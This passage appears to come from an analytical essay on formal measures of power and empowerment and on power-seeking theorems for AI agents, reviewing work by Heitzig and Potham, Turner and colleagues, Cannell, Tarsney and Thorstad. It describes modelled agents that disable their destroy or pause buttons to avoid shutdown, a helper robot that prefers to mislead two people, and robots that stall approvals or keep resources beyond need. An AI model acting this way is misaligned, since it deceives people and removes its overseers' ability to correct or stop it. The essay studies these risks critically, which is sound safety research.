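Goal revelation doesn't guarantee power either. Suppose someone holds one of two goals and attains it 90% of the time. Failure looks the same for both goals. An observer learns the goal whenever the person succeeds and nothing otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then swap the results, so that pursuing either goal brings about the other. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal, so goal revelation remains 0.9 bits. But the person never gets what they want, and both capabilities fall to zero.

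This result assumes that the person keeps acting as before. If the swap crossed the wires behind two buttons, someone who noticed could press the other button and succeed 90% of the time again. POWER assumes the best policy, so the swap would not change it, whereas capability measures what the person would achieve with their existing habits. Which is the better notion of power depends on how likely the person is to discover the swap, and with complicated controls they may never do so.

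### Fifty thousand random states

The toggle board and the crossed wires are deliberately extreme. To compare the measures in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state the person chose one of eight actions, and a random table gave the probability that each action would lead to each of five outcomes. Any of the five outcomes could be the person's goal, and the person always took the action most likely to produce it.

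The chain held in all 50,000 states, as it must if the proof and the code are correct. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. Identifying one of five goals takes 2.32 bits, so the observer usually remained quite uncertain. Most of this uncertainty came from random outcomes. A small part arose because the same action was best for two different goals in about a third of the states.

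Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of states that two measures rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Tau was 0.75 between empowerment and goal revelation, 0.62 between goal revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between empowerment and the floor. The floor rises with individual power, so both give the same ranking of states. A tau of 0.58 therefore means that empowerment and individual power rank about 79% of pairs in the same order.

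The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but that understates the agreement, since two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

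Agreement fell as the environments grew. Tau between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions, but 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The simulations also favour agreement by design, because every outcome is a goal and no wires are crossed. They suggest that empowerment is a reasonable stand-in for power in small worlds where everything an agent can affect matters to some goal. Most real settings are more like the toggle board, because an agent can affect countless details that matter to hardly any goal.

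### What an empowerment maximizer takes and what it leaves

An empowerment maximizer choosing between a room full of switches and a room with one useful door will tend to choose the switches. It may gather influence that neither it nor anyone else needs for any goal. This could still harm people. The switches on the board are worthless because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stipulated that they are. If the switches controlled other people's heating, an agent that took them over would deprive those people of something they wanted, even though the agent had no use for it.

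An empowerment maximizer may also pass up things that would help with nearly any goal, if their benefits come too late. Suppose it reaches a fork where it can't turn back. The left path leads to a hall with eight rooms, each one step away. The right path leads to a corridor that opens, after ten steps, onto a thousand rooms. With a horizon of five steps, the agent counts nine places it can reach from the hall and six from the start of the corridor, so it goes left. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.99, the hall has a POWER of 0.90 and the start of the corridor at least 0.95, so the corridor gives a patient agent more power. At γ = 0.5, the hall would have the higher POWER. POWER therefore also depends on how much the future matters, but the discount rate the agent applies to its goals determines this.

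Extending the horizon to ten steps would make the empowerment maximizer go down the corridor. But no horizon would make it collect resources whose effects it can't sense, even if those resources would make almost any goal easier to attain.

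## What happens when the objective counts someone else's options?

An empowerment maximizer gathers influence for itself because its objective counts its own options. A designer could instead put a person's actions and sensors into the empowerment formula, or put a minus sign in front of it. The designer therefore chooses whose options the objective counts and whether the agent gains or loses when the count rises.

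Changing whose options the objective counts may affect the agent's behaviour less than one would expect. If Anna starts keeping her sister's tank full instead of her own, she no longer values having a full tank for its own sake, but she may still need money, and a car to drive to her sister's.

### Pendulums that dominate or help

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, compared agents that differed only in whose empowerment they maximized. To calculate each agent's empowerment, they treated its own actions as signal and the other agents' actions as noise. Suppose an agent has a signal power of 15 and a sensor noise of 1. Its empowerment, measured as channel capacity, is ½ log₂(1 + 15/1) = 2 bits. If another agent's movements add 4 units of noise, its empowerment falls to ½ log₂(1 + 15/5) = 1 bit. Their algorithm adjusts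 each agent's action distribution in turn until no agent could raise its own empowerment by changing its distribution alone.

An egoistic agent takes the action that most increases its own empowerment, while an altruistic agent takes the one that most increases the empowerment of another agent chosen by the researchers.

In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge. Each pendulum sensed only its own angle. When each acted only to increase its own empowerment and one had a much stronger motor, the stronger one tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. The stronger pendulum got no reward for restraining the other; the restraint was a side effect of increasing its own control. When the motors were similar, both pendulums could reach the top, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant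 pendulum.

The researchers then made the right pendulum altruistic. The left one now reached the top over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it had failed when both were egoistic. They counted a pendulum as upright if it was within one radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical, which is a generous criterion.

In another simulation, a flock of 125 agents moved at constant speed and tended to copy their neighbours' headings. Without empowerment, the flock soon moved in a single direction and each agent lost most of its control over its own heading. Egoistic agents instead split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100, all the agents except the leader acted to increase the leader's empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose, and it moved against the rest, which lined up with each other. The helpers gave up their own freedom of direction, so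 an objective that counts one individual's options can reduce everyone else's.

These experiments show that when agents can only push and steer, it matters a good deal whose options the objective counts. They didn't test whether a helper would acquire resources, because there were none to acquire.

### Cannell's argument from convergence

Jacob Cannell, in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), proposes that advanced AI systems should maximize human empowerment. He argues from instrumental convergence that if knowledge, wealth and health help with almost any long-term goal, a system that gives people more of them will serve their goals without having to learn what those goals are. He also thinks that selfish and altruistic systems would need nearly the same parts, namely a model of the world that includes other agents and a module that estimates empowerment. They would differ in whose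 predicted future goes into the module.

But a small difference in design can be hard to produce by training. A commenter below the essay asks what training signal would make a system want to empower people. Someone who feels bad about another person's helplessness might help, but might also avoid thinking about that person. The commenter also doubts that a learned concept of empowerment would extend to unfamiliar cases. For example, the commenter can't say how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. Cannell replies that he means empowerment to be the system's core objective, not a concept it learns. Its designers then have to find a formula that works in unfamiliar cases.

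Convergence also supports maximizing empowerment less than Cannell claims. He argues that over long horizons the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals follow the same path, so maximizing empowerment is a safe substitute for maximizing any of them. However, the plans coincide only while people are acquiring the means to reach their goals. A woman who wants to raise five children and a woman who wants to sail round the world may both spend years saving money, but they will want to do different things with it. An AI system that knows only that both want money can't help either of them use it to reach her goal.

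Cannell accepts that convergence applies to the altruistic system too. It would at first seek empowerment for itself, and he expects that it would do best early on to invest in improving itself. Its plans would diverge from a selfish system's only later, depending on how far ahead each system looked. He calls this probably bad news, because people could not tell the two apart by the systems' words or actions. He suggests testing such systems in simulated worlds and inspecting their internal workings.

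On Cannell's account, a system still seeks power when its objective counts someone else's options instead of its own. It then values its own options as a means, as Ben does, rather than for their own sake, as Anna does.

### Keeping options and using them up

An agent that wants people to have options might try to stop them from using those options up. Cannell describes a grid-world experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to maximize the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. The assistant didn't know that the leader would get a reward at the end of a narrow tunnel. With a long planning horizon, the assistant opened a door for the leader and then got out of the way. With a short horizon, it blocked the leader's path, because an agent in the tunnel could reach few other places.

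The commenter raises the same problem for people, crediting it to Charlie Steiner. An AI system that maximized someone's empowerment would steer her toward accumulating resources, never spending them, and wanting to live that way. It would have no particular reason to preserve her present values. If making her hungrier for power would make her more effective, the commenter doesn't see how the formula would score that lower than giving her money.

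Cannell agrees that a long horizon favours saving over spending, but says designers could match the system's discount rate to the person's, so that it would give up some later options for earlier ones. They could also use a learned model of human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. On brainwashing, he argues that a system more capable than people could more easily generate the wealth itself than brainwash them.

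The reply about brainwashing is weak because it makes a person's values safe only as long as changing them is inefficient. Cannell expects that human minds could eventually become the limit on human empowerment, and that the system would then try to change them. He thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest, and that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to drift anyway. The commenter answers that those values decide what people would do with the future. Adding a model of human values is a better reply, but it gives up the claim that the system doesn't need one.

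Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power avoids the worst of this problem because it counts a goal only to the extent that the person would attain it. Suppose a woman has a voucher for any one of eight things, and a robot has to approve her purchase. With ζ = 2 and a discount rate of 0.99, she has 2.97 bits of power over these goals if the robot always approves at once, 2.72 bits if it approves one request in ten, and 0.99 bits if it approves one in a hundred. If it never approves, she can't attain any of them.

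A robot with this objective has a reason to let her use the voucher eventually, but also a reason to stall. If it approves one request in ten, she has slightly less power at each step but keeps her choice for ten steps on average. Heitzig and Potham find the same incentive in their own model, where a robot whose objective includes a person's later power asks for confirmation more often before it carries out an order.

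### An objective for a whole population

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, turn individual power into an objective for a robot that serves many people. Let X be a person's effective number of attainable goals, so that a person with 3 bits of power has X = 8. The robot's reward in a state is

U = −(Σ X^(−ξ))^η,

where the sum runs over all the people, and the robot maximizes the discounted total of U over time. The exponent ξ sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality between people, and η sets how strongly it avoids uneven power over time.

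For example, suppose that ξ and η are both 1 and that two people have two options each. The reward is −(1/2 + 1/2) = −1. If the robot leaves one person with a single option and gives the other a million, the reward is −1.000001, which is slightly worse. No number of options for the second person would make up for the first person's loss, because the reward would always stay below −1.

This protection is weaker in a larger group. If three people have two options each, the reward is −1.5. If one of them is left with a single option and the others get ten each, the reward rises to −(1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = −1.2, so the robot would make the trade. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k other people, who also start with two options each, can't outweigh the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to a thousand others would require a ξ of about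 10.

The robot predicts how a person would behave under each possible goal, without knowing or guessing which goals people actually have. In the 2025 version, people act partly from habit, which includes social norms, and otherwise choose better actions more often than worse ones. They also expect the robot to take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. This expectation gives the robot a reason to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons and then doing what the labels say, though Heitzig and Potham don't mean it as a realistic picture of people.

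The robot maximizes its objective only softly, choosing each action with a probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β), where Q is the action's expected future reward. With β = 5, an action with Q = −1 is 32 times as likely as one with Q = −2. Heitzig and Potham expect any measure of power to miss something important, and full maximization might push whatever it misses to an extreme. But a robot that maximizes softly sometimes takes bad actions, and they note that it would have a positive probability of flipping a switch that destroys the world.

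### Proofs, a simulation and conjectures

The 2026 paper derives formulas like these from axioms. One axiom requires that the total improve when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order. The axioms still leave some choices open. The axioms about time allow three kinds of formula, and Heitzig and Potham pick the one that discourages uneven power. For the capability to attain a single goal, they use the simplest formula that fits. The proofs therefore show what follows from certain values, so anyone who rejects those values can reject the objective.

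Heitzig and Potham also derive the robot's behaviour in a few small situations. In one, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the person keeps failing to confirm the order, the robot starts again. With a discount rate of 0.99, the person's capability to get what they want is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once, and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks twice, so a robot that cares only about the person's present power will ask once. The 2025 version predicted that it would ask twice, because its formula didn't discount the final, successful round of questions. The prediction that the robot will check before acting is therefore more reliable than the predicted number of checks.

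Another result concerns a single, perfectly rational person who is unsure what the robot will do. If the robot can bind itself to any plan, it does best to commit to the one it would have followed anyway, because the person can then take that plan into account.

The simulation is much more limited. In a small grid world, a locked door stood between a person and the green square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted, and its objective counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions without knowing the person's goal. But there was only one person on one map, and opening the door was an obvious way to increase the number of squares they could reach.

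Other predictions are conjectures, although the 2025 paper works through examples of several. The robot should follow social norms, because people who expect others to follow them get what they want more often. But it may also deceive people. In one example, two people can each cooperate or defect. If they have correct beliefs about each other, one cooperates and the other defects, and their chances of attaining their goals are 1/3 and 1. If each falsely believes that the other will defect, both cooperate and each has a 3/4 chance. With ζ = 2 and ξ = η = 1, the reward is −10 with correct beliefs and about −3.6 with false beliefs, so the robot prefers to mislead both people.

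The robot also limits people's freedom to give up their options. In another example, it can offer someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. If the person otherwise has 100 effective goals and the discount rate is 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance of them taking it is below about one in a million at each step. Few people would object to that, but the same reasoning applies to any irreversible choice that leaves someone with much less power, including deliberate ones.

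### Does the helper still seek power?

Both papers predict that the robot will protect its own existence. Heitzig and Potham (2026) analyze a robot that could disable its pause and destroy buttons. Leaving a button enabled gives the person an extra choice, but pausing the robot interrupts its help, and destroying it ends its help for good.

Suppose the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot's discount rate is 0.99. Heitzig and Potham's approximation implies that the robot would leave the destroy button enabled only if the chance of the person pressing it were below about one in a thousand at each step. It leaves the pause button enabled as long as the chance of the person using it is below about one in eleven. This pause threshold falls as the robot's estimate of its own usefulness rises.

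The robot's objective gives no value to the robot's survival or to its own options. The robot resists destruction for the same reason as Omohundro's chess machine, which is that it can't pursue its goal if it is destroyed. Making human options the goal strengthens this reason in one respect, because people can always use more help, so the task never ends the way a chess game does.

There is less evidence about resources, but the 2025 paper by Heitzig and Potham gives an example in which the robot ends up with more power than the person it serves. The robot opens one box of switches after another, and each switch controls some aspect of the world. Most of the switches have labels that only the robot can read. The robot hands over the switches whose labels the person can read, because they increase the person's power. It keeps the others, because handing them over would delay the next box and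 give the person nothing useful. If each box holds ten switches and the person can read the labels on four of them, after ten boxes the person has 40 switches and the robot has 60.

The robot didn't open the boxes to get the switches, and at this point it doesn't use them, so its power is a by-product of helping. But if the next box becomes available only after the robot has flipped the unreadable switches, it will flip them as a means to its goal.

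Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power overall. But the robot acts on a measure of human power that they expect to be incomplete, which is why they recommend soft maximization. If the measure is wrong, a robot that has disabled its destroy button and holds most of the switches is harder to correct. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that at each step it might break down or turn into an agent that minimizes human power. This should discourage it from making people dependent on it and from holding switches that a corrupted version of itself could misuse.

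### Penalizing changes in the agent's own abilities

An objective can also discourage power-seeking directly by reversing the sign. Simply subtracting the agent's empowerment from its reward would be a mistake, because a dead agent has zero empowerment and the agent would have a reason to destroy itself. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's attainable utility preservation, which they proposed in 2020, instead penalizes changes in either direction. Apart from a scaling factor, the agent's adjusted reward for taking action a in state s is

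R(s,a) − λ Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|.

R is the reward for the agent's task, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing for one step. The sum runs over a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't have to pursue. Qᵢ(s,a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel, and its auxiliary goals are reaching the roof and reaching the workshop. If it does nothing, its value for each auxiliary goal is 0.5. Taking a master key would raise both values to 0.9, a total change of 0.8. The key would also speed up the delivery, raising its reward from 1 to 1.2. With λ = 0.5, taking the key gives 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is less than the reward of 1 for delivering without it, so the robot leaves the key. With λ = 0.2, taking the key gives 1.04, so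 the robot takes it. The penalty discourages the robot from gaining power, but a large enough benefit to the task can still outweigh it.

The penalty also discourages the robot from resisting shutdown. If someone is about to switch it off in the next step, doing nothing would leave it unable to attain any of its auxiliary goals. Stopping the person would preserve its abilities, which is a large change from doing nothing, so resisting incurs a penalty. Heitzig and Potham's robot, by contrast, may gain by disabling the destroy button.

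However, the penalty measures only what the robot can do. Heitzig and Potham point out that such measures are defined from the agent's perspective and don't measure human capability. If the delivery robot always uses the lift, it could block the stairs without changing its ability to reach the roof or the workshop, and it would incur no penalty for trapping people who need the stairs. The penalty can also discourage the robot from giving up power. If it already holds the master key and a resident asks for it, handing it over would lower the robot's two values from 0.9 to 0.5, which would incur the same penalty as taking the key would have.

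## Do agents with ordinary goals keep options open anyway?

Omohundro's chess machine and Heitzig and Potham's robot have different goals, but neither could pursue its goal if it stopped existing. Turner and colleagues formalized this reasoning by proving theorems about optimal policies in Markov decision processes. In many environments, the action that leaves more options open is optimal for most reward functions, even if none of these functions explicitly rewards keeping options open.

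### Swapping the rewards

In a simple example, an agent sets a switch to "off" or "on". "Off" leads to a dead end, where the agent stays forever. "On" leads to a hub, where it can stay as long as it likes or enter one of three rooms, which it can never leave. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so only where it finally settles matters. It can settle in five places: the dead end, the hub and the three rooms.

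A reward function that gives 5 to the dead end, 1 to the hub, and 2, 3 and 4 to the rooms makes "off" the best choice. If the dead end and the hub swap rewards, the agent should instead choose "on" and wait at the hub, which is now worth 5. The same swap turns every reward function that favours "off" into one that favours "on", and it never turns two different functions into the same one. So at least as many reward functions favour "on" as favour "off".

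The swap works because the futures after "on" contain a relabelled copy of the futures after "off". After "off", the agent can only stay in one place forever. After "on", it can do the same by waiting at the hub, but it can also do other things. Turner and colleagues prove that, of any two actions, the one with more futures is optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount rate, if two conditions hold. Exchanging some pairs of states must turn every future open after the other action into a future open after this one, and the agent must have no other way to reach the states involved.

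Here "most" means most relabellings, which assign the same list of rewards to the states in different ways. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to the five places. The dead end, "off", gets the highest reward in 24 of them, so it is optimal in one case in five. The probability is also 1/5 if the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, since each place is equally likely to have the highest.

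Less patient agents choose "off" more often. When rewards are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the probability of choosing "off" is 0.5 − 0.3γ, which is 23% for γ = 0.9 and 35% for γ = 0.5. As γ approaches 0, the agent considers only the next state, and the dead end is as likely as the hub to have the higher reward.

Turner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to shutdown, which researchers often model as a state the agent can't leave. In their Pac-Man example, the player dies if it goes left but can reach thousands of lasting patterns of play by going in other directions. For most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score, an agent that maximizes average reward won't go left.

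### Spending options and hoarding them

Most agents that choose "on" don't stay at the hub. Out of every five agents with random rewards, on average one settles in the dead end, one at the hub and three in the rooms. An agent that enters a room gives up every other option. With uniformly random rewards and a patient agent, the hub has a POWER of 0.8, while the dead end and each room have 0.5. Choosing "on" therefore leads to more POWER than choosing "off", but entering a room then reduces it to 0.5. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that such agents tend not to end up in any one particular place where they could stay, whether that is the hub or the dead end.

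By contrast, an agent that maximizes one-step empowerment always chooses "on", because it can reach four places from the hub (2 bits) and only one from the dead end (0 bits). It then waits at the hub forever, because entering a room would reduce its empowerment from 2 bits to 0. A longer horizon doesn't change this, because the same four places remain within reach.

The reward maximizer keeps its options open to use one of them, as Ben does with his full tank. The empowerment maximizer waits at the hub, like an extreme version of Anna who never leaves the petrol station because driving would use up petrol. A quarter of the reward maximizers that choose "on" also wait at the hub, but only because the hub happens to have the highest reward.

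### When power is a detour

The definition of POWER doesn't guarantee that optimal policies lead to more of it. Turner and colleagues show this with an environment where one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the action with more POWER is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

A road layout can produce these numbers. A driver can go straight to a junction that leads to two towns, or first turn into a lay-by, where she can park for good or carry on to the junction. The lay-by has more POWER because she can end up in three places from there, but only two from the junction. But only one driver in three likes the lay-by best. The others drive straight to the junction because going through the lay-by would delay them by a step. The swap argument doesn't apply because relabelling the places can't remove this delay.

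An empowerment maximizer with a long enough planning horizon would pull into the lay-by and stay there. For a driver trying to reach a town, the lay-by's extra option isn't worth even a short delay.

### What the count leaves out

The figure of 1/5 counts all relabellings equally, so it isn't the probability that any actual agent will choose "off". Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some relabellings than others, since designers usually try to write a good reward function. If a designer gives the dead end the highest reward, an optimal agent will choose "off" every time.

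The theorems also concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues point out that many real tasks are only partly observable and that trained policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to generalize but haven't proved it. In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculated that training with different rewards would give agents different internal goals, and that most reward settings would therefore produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that this speculation goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own detailed argument.

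Training can also lead an agent to value a means to its goal for its own sake. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also came to value collecting keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An optimal policy for opening chests would have used the keys, so trained agents may not follow the pattern at the hub, where agents keep options only until they can use one.

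### Taking resources

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. A 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad describes in detail, deals with resources directly. An agent divides resources among the regions of a small universe and maximizes the regions' total utility. In one version, each region consists of bits, and the agent values each 1 according to its region's weight. It can gain a unit of energy by turning a 1 into a useless X, and spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1.

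For example, people might live in a region with ten 1s and a weight of 1, while another region has ten 0s and a weight of 3. The agent will destroy all ten of the people's bits, because it loses 10 points there and gains 30 in the other region. The agent doesn't value energy for its own sake and spends every unit it takes.

Thorstad replies that the agent's designers choose the weights. If they gave the people's region a high weight, the agent would move resources into it instead. He is right that the model gives no reason to expect a low weight. The model does show that an agent can take resources even if its objective only counts 1s, but the weights determine who loses them.

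### Measuring POWER on grids

POWER is hard to calculate by hand in larger environments. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, mapped it by computer for a series of posts on grid worlds. He gave every cell an independent random reward between 0 and 1. On a 3 × 3 grid, POWER was highest in the centre, which is at most two steps from any other cell. The corners, which are up to four steps from other cells, had less.

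In a maze, the distribution of POWER depended on the discount rate γ. At γ = 0.01, all junctions had about the same POWER, corridors had less and dead ends had the least. At γ = 0.99, a few cells near the centre of the maze had the highest values. Harris found the same contrast on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

These maps show where an agent would be well placed for many goals, not where it would go. On the 3 × 3 grid, a patient agent with random rewards settles in the cell with the highest reward, which is the centre only one time in nine. The differences on the maps can also be small. Turner and colleagues' result about states that an agent can move between freely implies that POWER at γ = 0.99 differs by at most 0.01 between neighbouring cells.

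Harris also put two agents on a grid, one representing a human and the other a dominant AI system. Even when their goals were unrelated, they tended to compete over useful positions. Harris reports in the last post of the series that this effect was stronger when the agents couldn't occupy the same cell. However, Harris accepts that the set-up represents the extreme case of an AI system far ahead of people, and isn't a good model of the period before that.

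### Ranking positions without knowing the goal

Tarsney wanted a more general account than the one given by theorems about agents rewarded at every step. His agents choose within a finite decision tree, assign a utility to each final outcome and maximize expected utility. He draws an agent's utilities at random to represent ignorance about its goals. He assumes only that the draw favours no outcome in advance, rules out no range of utility functions, and has no chance of making the agent indifferent among all outcomes.

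A position's power depends on which lotteries the agent can bring about from it, where a lottery assigns a probability to every outcome. In the simplest comparison, one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. For example, suppose one position guarantees tea, another offers a choice between tea and coffee, and half of all agents prefer coffee while the other half prefer tea. Agents that prefer coffee choose the second position. Agents that prefer tea are indifferent and toss a coin, so three quarters of all agents choose the second position.

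Extra power sometimes helps an agent whatever its goal. Suppose one position makes three outcomes equally likely, while another lets the agent choose one outcome to have a probability of 1/2 and leaves the other two at 1/4 each. Any agent that isn't indifferent among the three outcomes prefers the second position. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may come close to this in practice. Survival and free information fit his account too, because a living agent can usually get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing, and an informed agent can always ignore what it has learned.

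Agents may also take risks to gain power. For example, an agent that values three equally likely outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 has an expected utility of 0.5. Suppose it could instead gamble on gaining the ability to choose the outcome, with probability p of failing and getting the worst one. It would choose the best outcome if it succeeded, so the gamble has an expected utility of 1 − p, and the agent would accept any risk of failure below one half.

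Gallow objects to similarly simple definitions of power because they make power trivially useful. Tarsney agrees that his first results are elementary and that real choices nearly always close off something. He therefore also compares positions after relabelling their outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. But one position can then offer more lotteries without more agents choosing it. Suppose that going up leads to outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Agents that prefer A to B go up and agents that prefer B to A go down, so half go each way, just as they would if going down offered only the first of its two lotteries.

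Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent exclude any one, leaving the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which raises that outcome's probability to 25%. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the boost, which gives it 0.25 instead of 0.11. Predicting which position a random agent will tend to choose therefore requires knowing which kind of agent is more common.

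The best reply is that we rarely know so little about an agent's goals. Even a rough idea of how its utilities are distributed can settle the comparison. If the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the boost has an average value of 0.57 and the veto 0.55, so a measure like POWER ranks the boost higher. Tarsney could accept this, since his point is that the ranking needs such information. His theorem is then less of an obstacle to prediction, but we can't predict behaviour from power alone, because we also need to know something about the agent's goals.

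An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. That much power is almost as good as possible for every goal, so it will tempt most agents unless they would have to sacrifice a lot to get it or already expect to do well. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, an agent that expects 0.95 without absolute power would accept at most a 5% risk of the worst outcome to gain it. Tarsney expects his results to be much less predictive in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope to control everything.

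Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, a group is ordering pizza and everyone would go along with whatever toppings anyone suggested, so each person has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't give way.

### Thorstad's case for a weak thesis

Thorstad argues that the theorems support too weak a claim to justify fears of catastrophe. Those fears are justified only if many agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently cost humanity control. Turner and colleagues show that many goals favour avoiding shutdown, but an agent can do that without taking over the world. It might also want a better position in order to save the whales, for example. Thorstad also cites Gallow's point that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

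This is a fair objection to anyone who infers catastrophe directly from the theorems. But the claim that power-seeking needs an option-keeping objective covers any degree of power-seeking, so an agent that avoids shutdown for the sake of the whales is relevant to that claim even if it never harms anyone.

Thorstad also objects to counting states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If 96 such states replaced the dead end in the hub example, each with its own random reward, a patient agent would choose "off" with 96% probability. Designers could then solve the shutdown problem by telling agents about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that these states are all much the same, then the number of states doesn't determine its choice, and counting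 them can't show that agents will avoid shutdown either.

Turner and colleagues could answer that states should have separate random rewards only if they differ in ways that goals are likely to be about. Which sheep an agent counts makes no difference to whether a parcel arrives, so all 96 states should share one reward. The probability of "off" then returns to 1/5. This is a good answer, but it depends on an assumption about which differences matter to an agent's goals. If the differences between the three rooms were also irrelevant, the rooms would share one reward and the probability would be 1/3.

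Thorstad also objects that relabellings are of little use for predicting how a given agent will behave, since it acts on its own rewards, not swapped versions of them. Relabellings matter only if the agent's training could easily have produced the swapped versions. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. There are many other ways to harm her, but their number doesn't make him much more likely to choose one. He adds that the theorems assume agents are capable enough to overpower humanity but leave out the moral understanding that might stop them.

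The best reply is that a designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown must ensure that no other outcome ranks above shutdown. If each alternative independently has a 1% chance of mistakenly getting a higher reward, the chance of at least one mistake is about 4% with four alternatives and 98% with 400. Thorstad's example suggests that the mistakes wouldn't be independent, because someone who cares about the old lady has a reason to reject every way of harming her. So the disagreement is largely about whether training gives agents general values that cover many cases, or something more like a separate value for each case.

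No theorem about relabellings can settle that. Thorstad's evidence includes a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving moral reasons. The refusal shows that a model can recognize a bad plan when someone describes it, but is weak evidence about what an agent would do while pursuing a goal by itself.

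### What this means for the "only if" claim

An agent can seek power even if its objective has no explicit term that rewards keeping options open, so the strong version of the claim, that every power-seeker has such a term, is false. Suppose the agent at the switch gets a reward of 1 in the second room and 0 everywhere else. Its objective has no term for options, yet it chooses "on", which leads to more POWER than "off" when POWER averages over uniform rewards. A short program can find this policy, so the counterexample doesn't depend on how advanced AI systems will behave.

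The middle version allows agents to keep options open as a means to some other goal, but it isn't clear that this agent does so. It goes to the hub to reach the second room and has no use for the other two. If someone locked those two, it would still choose "on". Ben's situation is different because he doesn't yet know which road he will need, so he fills his tank in case of a diversion.

An agent with Ben's kind of uncertainty values several options. Suppose one of the three rooms is worth 1 and the other two are worth nothing, the agent learns which room is valuable only at the hub, and the dead end is worth 0.5. With all three rooms open, "on" is worth 1, so the agent chooses it. With only one room open, "on" is worth 1/3, so the agent chooses "off". In the theorems of Turner and colleagues, by contrast, each agent knows its own reward function and takes the best path. Only the observer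 is uncertain, and the tendency towards more options appears only across many possible reward functions.

The agent bound for the second room is a counterexample to the middle version if option-keeping requires some use for the alternatives. A defender could drop that requirement and say that the agent keeps open the one option it intends to use, but then every agent that avoids cutting itself off from its goal counts as an option-keeper. The defender could also deny that the agent seeks power, since the extra power is only a by-product of its route. But Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing where actions lead, regardless of why the agent takes them.

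## Does robust convergence on a target require keeping options open?

The agent that heads for the second room had an alternative, since it could have set the switch to "off". Other systems reach a target even though nothing in them could have acted differently. Flint's definition of an optimizing system covers both kinds because it requires only robust convergence on a target. The examples in *The ground of optimization* range from a rolling ball to a robot, so they can help show whether more robust systems need more options.

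### Four systems that converge

| System | What it withstands | Does it have actions? | Does it gather anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Pushes that leave it inside the valley | No | No |
| Program that computes the square root of 2 | Changes to its current estimate | Only one fixed correction for each estimate | No |
| Tree | Moved soil, lost leaves and branches, a felled trunk | It grows, but no separate part decides how | Energy, water and nutrients |
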